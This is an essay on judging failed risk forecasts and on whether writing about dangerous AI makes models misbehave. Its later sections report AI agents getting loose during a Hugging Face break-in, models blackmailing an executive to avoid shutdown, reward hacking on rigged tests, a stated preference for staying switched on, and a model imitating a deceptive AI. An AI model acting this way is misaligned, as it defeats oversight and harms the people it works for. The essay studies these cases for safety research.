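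It is sometimes reasonable to feel safer after a safe result. If engineers are only guessing that each drive has a one-in-five chance of wrecking the rover, two safe drives are a reason to lower that guess a little. If they know the risk from many tests, the third drive is exactly as dangerous as the first. People go wrong when they lower a well-established estimate after two safe drives, or lower a guess much further than two drives can justify. NASA's managers did something similar with the shuttle's damaged O-rings.

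A near miss can also make people more careful, depending on how they interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who saw the event as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the danger and took more risks the next time, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern appeared in decisions about hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different amounts of real experience of the hazard.

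If a storm brings down a tree one metre from a bedroom, one member of the family may conclude that the house can survive a hurricane, while another wants to cut down the remaining trees. They could settle the argument by asking whether the tree missed the roof because of a precaution, such as somebody tying it back, or because of luck, such as the wind blowing from the west. The break-in at Hugging Face, if it was a near miss, involved some of both, since people shut the agents down but took days to notice that they were loose.

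### Do false alarms wear out trust?

In Aesop's fable, a shepherd boy raises so many false alarms about a wolf that the villagers don't come when one appears. Tornado warnings are a good test of whether real people behave like the villagers, because about three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) found that, other things being equal, American tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that share raised expected deaths by 12 to 29% and expected injuries by 14 to 32%. They estimate that a national fall in the share during the years they studied reduced deaths by 4 to 11%.

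A later study, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), found nothing like this. Lim and colleagues surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States and compared their answers with their counties' warning records. Residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were, and their impressions were unrelated to the actual share of false alarms in their county. That share also did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to say they would take shelter next time. Lim and colleagues conclude that fears of a complacent public may be overblown.

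Lim and colleagues relied on what people told them, and someone who sincerely intends to go to the basement may stay on the sofa when the siren sounds. Simmons and Sutter counted the dead and injured, which is harder to get wrong, but they could not see why people had died. Places with many false alarms may also differ in some way that the statistics missed. And if people don't know how many false alarms there have been, as the surveys suggest, it is unclear how those alarms could make them complacent. The casualty figures deserve more weight because they reflect what people did, but the false-alarm effect is less certain than its fame suggests. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) accepts that warnings for hazards with many false alarms become less effective at getting people to act in advance, and advises agencies to be open with the public, which can reduce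 scepticism.

A warning that is usually false can still be worth obeying. Suppose three out of four tornado warnings are false and each one means half an hour in the basement. A family that obeys all four loses two hours and is in the basement for the one tornado. The same rate of false alarms would be absurd for orders to evacuate a city for a month. The acceptable rate depends on how disruptive each precaution is and what it might prevent, so a forecaster who is wrong most of the time may still be giving good advice.

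Nobody seems to have measured whether failed predictions about AI reduce trust the way false tornado warnings do. The effect might be more unfair with AI, because one agency issues tornado warnings, whereas anybody can publish a warning about AI. A reader who remembers a false warning, such as the story of Alpha the robot shooting its inventor, may hold it against someone who had nothing to do with it.

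### Forecasts that nobody can confirm

Nobody would be alive to look back on a forecast of human extinction that came true, so people can only ever find forecasts that failed or whose date has not yet come. People in any world that still had people could therefore say truthfully that every past prediction of the end of the world was wrong.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made a related argument about natural disasters in *Anthropic shadow*, published in 2010. Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars by counting how often these have struck in the past. But our own past cannot include a disaster that left no one alive to study it. The paper concludes that such counts systematically underestimate the risk of the most destructive disasters. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, which disputes the argument, explains that it implies a larger error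 for catastrophes that people are less likely to survive.

Imagine 1,000 planets with intelligent life. On 500 of them, terrible impacts are common, and only 10% of these planets still have inhabitants after a million years. On the other 500, impacts are rare, and 90% still have inhabitants. Surviving astronomers on both kinds of planet find no past impact that wiped everyone out. According to the shadow argument, they can't use this clean record to work out which kind of planet they live on, because no astronomer could have found anything else.

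In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas argues that the shadow does not bias estimates from the historical record in this way. The imaginary planets show how such an objection can work. An astronomer's survival is evidence that his planet is safe, even though he could not have observed his own extinction. Of the surviving planets, 50 are dangerous and 450 are safe, so an astronomer who knows only that his planet has survived should be 90% confident that it is safe.

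A defender of the anthropic shadow can reply that we have only one Earth, and that counting survivors across many planets assumes the disputed point, that we may treat our own existence as evidence. Philosophers have not settled this. *Against Anthropic Shadow* rejects the effect but calls its conclusion "extremely uncertain". The dispute matters less for AI than for asteroids, because there is no long record of dangerous AI to correct and because everyone can still see accidents that fall short of extinction.

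If survival does count as evidence against a forecast of extinction, it counts for more when the forecast gave extinction a higher probability. The low end of Evan Hubinger's estimate of the chance of extinction within a decade is 10%. Suppose a sceptic says 1%, and an observer thinks the two figures are equally likely to be right. Survival to 2036 would be 90% likely on Hubinger's figure and 99% likely on the sceptic's. If people are still here then, the observer's belief in Hubinger's figure should fall from 50% to 90 ÷ (90 + 99), or about 48%. Had Hubinger said 90%, it would fall to about 9%.

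Anyone who gave extinction a 10% chance in 2026 thought survival was the most likely outcome. Newspapers in 2036 may well still report that the doomsayers of 2026 were wrong.

### How often are alarms false?

In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of a 2013 European Environment Agency report, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 alleged false alarms, cases in which critics said that governments had regulated something harmless. They judged only four to be real false alarms: swine flu in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and southern leaf blight, a disease of maize.

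They found that the risk was real in about a third of the cases. For example, an American government programme found that acid rain, which critics had dismissed, had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. In another third, the evidence was uncertain or disputed. The rest did not qualify for other reasons, for instance because regulators had never acted.

The four false alarms were not all harmless. After an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came. The campaign caused some deaths and drew resources away from other health risks. The warning was not necessarily foolish, because officials had to decide before they could know whether the virus would spread. Hansen and Tickner asked whether the danger turned out to be real, not whether it was reasonable to fear it.

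A study of 88 alleged overreactions concludes that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with warnings that people wrongly ignored. The evidence can't support this because of how the researchers chose and defined the cases. They searched for claims of overreaction, and most of the 88 came from a handful of books and articles by critics. A sample of famous complaints can't show what share of all warnings are false.

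Their definition also keeps the number low. To count as a false alarm, a warning had to have led to regulation, so the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count, although it frightened a great many parents. Most warnings about AI could not count either, since governments have not acted on them. The definition also required at least 67% confidence that there was no harm, and anything less certain counted as undecided. One undecided case was whether mobile phones cause brain tumours. A review later commissioned by the World Health Organization found no link in 2024. Excluding the undecided cases and those that failed for other reasons leaves about 29 real risks and four false alarms, so roughly one in eight was false instead of one in 22.

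The count of real risks may also be too high. Hansen and Tickner used the same 88 cases as an earlier study, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007). Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, objected that this earlier study called highly uncertain risks real when nobody had demonstrated any harm. For example, it treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that the danger from dioxin was real. Cox shows that the study's criteria would miss false alarms if there were any, but not how many of the 88 cases were false alarms.

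The review supports the narrower claim that a warning's reputation as a false alarm is weak evidence that it was one. People who wanted to prove that governments overreact listed their best examples, and many of the dangers on that list were probably real.

### When the flying saucers did not come

In 1954 Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter secretly joined the group. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), they reported that when neither the saucers nor the flood came, Martin announced that the group had spread so much light that the flood had been called off. Her followers, who had avoided publicity until then, began telephoning newspapers. Festinger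 explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that conflicts with the facts. He argued that the believers relieved this discomfort by winning converts. The book became the standard account of why people cling to failed predictions.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"*, Kelly (2025) uses Festinger's newly unsealed papers to argue that the account is false and that the researchers knew it. Kelly shows that the group had been seeking converts for months before the prophecy failed. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and the researchers' own notes describe a "vigorous attempt" to convert some teenage boys. The group dissolved soon after the failure. Martin later produced 24 volumes of teachings but did not defend the prediction in any of them.

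The researchers also influenced what they were supposed to be observing, including the book's best scene of believers explaining away a failure. Martin's followers revered one of the psychologists, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night of the failure, he mocked Martin's first attempt at an explanation, then went outside, told Laughead he was losing his faith and begged for reassurance. Laughead answered with a long speech that included the words "I can't afford to doubt", and Riecken took it as confirmation of Festinger's theory. Riecken then went back in and declared his doubts gone, and Martin brightened up and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

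Kelly has strong evidence about the group's recruiting and the researchers' interference, but weaker evidence that Martin recanted. She told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucermen to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that "maybe it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly reads these remarks as a retreat, but they also look like attempts to rescue the prophecy by changing what it meant. The historian Aaron Gulyas says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Kelly could have paid more attention to how the leaders' belief in UFOs deepened, and that the study's flaws do not undermine cognitive dissonance as much as Kelly seems to think. Kelly answers that the flood prophecy was never a test of a general belief in aliens.

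In *Debunking When Prophecy Fails*, a LessWrong forum discussion of the article, a commenter points out that if Kelly is right, the psychologists fit their own theory better than Martin did, because their prediction failed and they responded by promoting it vigorously.

Later studies of other groups mostly found that failed prophecies made believers less keen to seek converts. Kelly also notes that groups that survive a failed prophecy are easier to find than groups that collapse, so scholars may have overestimated how often groups survive. So we should not assume that people who warn about AI would become more fervent if their predicted dates passed without disaster, or that someone who still believes a warning after a failed date is protecting a delusion.

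### Which defences are fair?

There is better evidence on how experts defend failed forecasts. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked 284 experts to predict political and economic events, and later asked those who had been wrong to explain themselves. He identified seven defences. The conditions in the right-hand column are not his.

| Defence | When it is fair |
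|---|---|
| "The condition I named never came about" | The forecaster stated the condition beforehand |
| "Something from outside intervened" | It was not the kind of event the forecast should have allowed for |
| "I was almost right" | Records from the time show how close it came |
| "Only the timing was off" | The forecaster was unsure of the date from the start |
| "Nobody can predict such things" | The forecaster had claimed little confidence |
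| "It was the right mistake to make" | Ignoring a true warning would have cost much more than heeding a false one |
| "The unlikely outcome happened" | The forecaster's probabilities have held up over many other forecasts |

Any of these defences can be true. Somebody who predicted that Quebec would leave Canada could fairly say it almost happened, because 49.4% voted for independence in the 1995 referendum. Tetlock was suspicious because experts used the defences selectively. Those whose forecasts had failed were keen to argue that things could easily have gone the other way, while those who had been right rarely said they had almost been wrong.

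"Only the timing was off" is probably the most common defence in arguments about AI. Suppose two forecasters are both 90% sure that a dangerous kind of AI will arrive some day. Anna gives an 80% chance that it arrives by the end of 2030, 10% that it arrives later and 10% that it never does. Ben gives 20%, 70% and 10%. If 2030 ends without it, both must rule out the first outcome and compare the other two. Ben's confidence that it will arrive some day barely falls, to 70 ÷ (70 + 10), or about 88%, while Anna's falls to 10 ÷ (10 + 10), or 50%. Ben can fairly say that the date was never the main part of his forecast, but Anna can say so only if she admits that she is now much less sure the AI will ever arrive.

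Sceptics can use the same defences. Someone who predicts every year that the AI boom is about to collapse may also say that only the timing was wrong. If their predictions were as confident as Anna's, they should lose confidence at the same rate as her.

Someone who recommended precautions because of a 5% chance of catastrophe can reasonably say "It was the right mistake to make", much like a forecaster who issues a tornado warning. The defense does not work for someone who said that catastrophe was certain, because that person also got the probability wrong, and the severity of a catastrophe does not excuse that error.

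## Can predicting a machine revolt help to cause one?

A prediction is self-fulfilling if it helps to bring about what it predicts, and self-defeating if it helps to prevent it. Stories and warnings about dangerous AI might be self-fulfilling in two ways. AI models learn from human writing and might copy the rebellious machines described in it. The warnings may also have encouraged people to build powerful AI sooner. Researchers have tested the first idea in experiments, with mixed results. The evidence for the second is historical and much harder to judge.

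### Merton's bank

In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton, who coined the term, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose customers hear a false rumour that it is insolvent. They all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it can't pay everyone at once. Whoever started the rumour can then cite the failure as proof that they were right all along. Merton called this a "reign of error". In a footnote, he named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so that it does not come true.

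Under Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy must be false at first. If a bank is already insolvent, a rumour of its insolvency is true, even if the rumour hastens its collapse. Warnings about AI are self-fulfilling in this sense only if AI would have been safe without them. Even if it would not have been, the warnings could still have made a bad outcome somewhat more likely or earlier.

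Merton also described what happens when people abandon such a belief. White trade unionists in America excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers, which left many Black workers with little work except replacing strikers. Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where unions began to admit Black workers. Researchers can try something similar with an AI model by removing writing about AI from its training data and seeing whether it behaves better.

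### How a model might learn from stories

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, explain how fiction could affect an AI model's behaviour:

1. In pretraining, the model learns to predict how texts continue. To continue a story well, it has to work out how each character would behave, so it learns to imitate a huge range of characters, including fictional AIs.
2. Its developers then train it to respond as one particular character, a helpful assistant.
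3. The model learns that this assistant is an AI, and fills in what the developers left out with what it has read about AIs. Marks and colleagues consider the Terminator and HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, bad role models.
4. In a situation that its later training did not cover, the model may behave as an AI in a story would.

Marks and colleagues wrote the start of a line of reasoning for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, mentioning a secret goal it must not reveal. The model continued with "making paperclips". Anthropic had no reason to reward an interest in paperclips, so the model almost certainly got the idea from writing about AI risk. The example shows where a model gets the details when it plays a villain. Because the researchers supplied the secret goal, it doesn't show that a model would play one without prompting.

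A less artificial example occurred during Claude 4's training. According to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, the model sometimes took on the role of a deceptive AI from published Anthropic research transcripts, and the company had to take extra steps to stop this. Alexander Turner, a Google DeepMind researcher who has done much to draw attention to the problem, told Transformer that it was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

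### What happens when researchers change the text?

For *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues gave Anthropic's models extra training on invented documents. One set described Claude as prone to cheating on its tasks, and another described it as never cheating. Neither contained examples to copy. The first set raised the largest model's rate of cheating from 4.7% to 9.1%, and the second lowered it to 3.5%. The researchers then repeated the experiment with a smaller model and gave it realistic further training. The worst effects almost disappeared, but some milder ones remained.

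Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) went further in *Alignment Pretraining* by training four models from scratch, changing only the text about AI. The models were very small by current standards, each with 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The researchers gave them thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions and counted how often they chose the misaligned one. They had based the extra training documents on some of these situations but not the others.

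| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions used for the documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The experiment in the second row is the closest anyone has come to Merton's test, and it supports the idea that existing writing about AI makes models behave worse. But the filter removed about 9% of the training documents, including ordinary discussion of AI as well as uprising stories and warnings, so we can't tell which kind of writing was responsible.

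The third row is much less alarming than it looks, because the extra documents about misaligned AI made no difference on the separate questions and a model choosing at random would have scored 50%. After all four models went through the same further training, the one trained on these documents also made fewer misaligned choices than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. The documents about good behaviour had a lasting benefit. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

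In March 2026 OpenAI tried the same documents on a larger model, similar to its o4-mini. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the documents had the expected effect on questions like those of Tice and colleagues, though a smaller one. OpenAI then trained the models to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On more realistic tests, such as impossible programming tasks on which they might cheat, the models trained on documents about good AIs no longer differed consistently from those trained on documents about bad AIs. On one test of concern for human well-being, the model trained on documents about bad AIs did better.

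### Did evil robots teach Claude to blackmail?

In 2025 Anthropic published a test in which an AI agent learns from a company's emails that it is about to be shut down, and that the man responsible is having an affair. Models from several companies sometimes tried to blackmail him. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for Claude's behaviour. Its safety training might have accidentally encouraged blackmail, another part of its training might have done so, or its safety training might not have covered such situations, leaving it to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining.

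The researchers concluded that the third was largely responsible. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, with hardly any examples of an agent using tools. In a related test, Claude misbehaved more often when the researchers gave it a different name. This fits the idea that it had learned good behaviour partly as a trait of a character called Claude.

The researchers then trained a model on stories about AIs behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. In a separate experiment, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through further training with rewards.

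A fairly small set of conversations in which Claude gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas was a more efficient remedy than stories, reducing misbehaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%. About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations much like the tests reduced it only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

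The press simplified these findings. The headline of Leistner (2026), *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, presents the stories as the established cause. Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude "most likely" learned what to expect of AIs from science fiction, but they did not test this by training a Claude without science fiction. Good stories reduced the blackmail, but that doesn't prove bad stories caused it.

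Documents helped at Anthropic and did little at OpenAI, possibly because Anthropic's explained the principles that its own model should follow, whereas OpenAI's described invented AIs in invented situations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that documents about a model's principles can change which values it learns from identical later training. The two companies also trained their models differently afterwards, so the comparison is only suggestive.

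### Or do the rewards teach it?

The AI Futures Project has often heard that its *AI 2027* scenario could teach AIs to behave like the ones it describes. Its response, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that what developers reward matters far more than what a model reads. If rewards for success can teach an AI to ignore its makers' wishes, as the scenario warned, they can do so even if the AI has never read about a rebellious machine.

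Jose and Stastny (2026) provide evidence for this in *Shallow Beliefs*. They gave a 70-billion-parameter model programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that it could pass only by cheating. Once it had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in unrelated situations, including ones where it could frame a colleague or use blackmail to block a plan to monitor it. In another run, they first trained the model on about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as acceptable and useful for finding faults. The model then spoke well of cheating, but became even more misaligned when it learned to cheat. Telling the model that cheating was allowed during training on the programming problems did counter the misalignment.

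*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that rewarding a model for good traits in realistic situations improved its conduct well beyond those situations.

But training text may help explain why a model that learns to cheat at programming would also blackmail someone. According to Marks and colleagues, training a model to cheat makes it more like the sort of character who cheats, and it learned what such characters are like from human writing. Most of that writing has nothing to do with AI. A commenter on Turner's post *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* gives a similar example. Researchers had looked for the training texts that most influenced a model's stated preference for staying switched on. The most influential was a script about HAL 9000, but the second was about a man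 dying of thirst who tries to wave away a snake. Nick Bostrom argued that an AI might also resist being switched off without imitating anyone, because staying on would help it achieve its goal.

The Hugging Face break-in fits the reward explanation better than the story explanation, because the agents were trying to get a better test score, not survival or power.

To separate the explanations, a company could train two large models from scratch, one on ordinary text and one on text that contains nothing about AI. It could then give one copy of each model the same tasks with rewards that could be won by cheating, and another copy of each tasks on which cheating never paid. If the two copies that could gain from cheating misbehaved equally often, the stories would not be to blame. If only the copies trained on ordinary text misbehaved, the stories would matter a great deal. The experiment would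 be expensive, since even the small models that Tice and colleagues trained each took about 20,000 hours of computing on advanced AI chips.

### Should people stop writing about it?

*Consider keeping your threat models private*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, advises people not to publish highly novel or especially catastrophic ideas about what AI might do. The AI Futures Project answers that one more story is "a drop in the ocean". That is a fair defence of any one writer, but it doesn't settle whether such writing is harmful in aggregate, and removing most of it from training data did improve the small models. A text about a particular model may also matter more than one about AI in general, as Anthropic's published transcripts seem to have done.

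The project's better argument is that AI companies can filter their training text, or add examples of good behaviour, far more easily than anyone could persuade the world to stop discussing AI. Turner agrees, and added a note to his post asking people to intervene in AI training rather than in human conversations. Another commenter on the post points out that companies would not know to filter anything if nobody had talked about misaligned AI.

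### Did the warnings speed up AI?

Predictions could also help to cause a revolt by influencing people. Marcus, in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, argues that those who warned of imminent, world-changing AI wanted to slow it down but sped it up. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity, helped to make them rich, and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation's survival. He suspects that this is partly why the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, put pressure on Anthropic when it refused to let the military use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

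Publicity from the open letter of March 2023 and the extinction statement that May can't have started the AI boom, because ChatGPT was already enormously popular and Microsoft had already announced a new multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. The warnings may have added to the boom, but Marcus doesn't measure by how much, and companies and politicians who never mentioned extinction were promoting AI too. His claim that the people giving warnings oversold the technology looks weaker after the AI breakthroughs in mathematics later in 2026.

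The founding of OpenAI and Anthropic is better evidence. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That December he, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI. In 2021 people who had left OpenAI partly over safety concerns founded Anthropic. Both companies became leading developers of AI.

In 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate artificial general intelligence. He said Yudkowsky had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic who wanted to stop his work, but he was in a good position to know why OpenAI began. A forum discussion, *Examples of self-fulfilling prophecies in AI alignment*, links to Altman's post as a possible example. It also suggests *Situational Awareness*,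 Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which urged the United States to reach superintelligence before China.

The founders usually reply that someone would have built the technology anyway, probably with less attention to safety. Altman told Musk in 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be better if someone other than Google did it first. This argument has some merit. Google researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and Google had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely. Without OpenAI, similar systems would very likely still have appeared, but perhaps some years later, and researchers could have used that time to work on safety.

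It is harder to say whether there would have been less safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have published much of the research on misalignment, including several of the experiments above. But some of that research also made AI more marketable. In 2017 safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop a method of training AI on human judgements of its behaviour, and this method later made ChatGPT polite and useful enough for millions of people to want it.

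"Someone will build it anyway" can also be a self-fulfilling prediction. A customer who knows that Merton's bank is sound still has good reason to withdraw her money if she expects everyone else to do so. Merton also described two nations that make war more likely by arming because each thinks it is inevitable. AI companies that race because they expect their rivals to are in much the same position. Jacob Coxon made this complaint about his colleagues when he resigned from Anthropic. The prediction may still be true, since one company stopping would not stop the others, but the companies have helped to make it true.

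### Warnings that led to safeguards

Warnings have also led people to fund work on prevention. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, had directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment. That figure doesn't show whether the research made AI safer.

Companies have also changed their plans after seeing their own models misbehave. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how staff found new kinds of failure in a model built for long tasks, suspended access to it, and added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. OpenAI published this the day before it disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

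The blackmail test is the clearest case of a warning that changed the behavior it warned about. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team as saying the exercise was meant to give policymakers results "visceral enough to land with people". It also gave Anthropic a problem to fix. The company first trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on similar scenarios. That model's rate of blackmail fell almost to zero, but in unfamiliar situations it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods and which never misbehaved in the original tests. Kutasov and colleagues caution that other situations might still provoke it. If none ever does, the original warning may look exaggerated because of the preparedness paradox.
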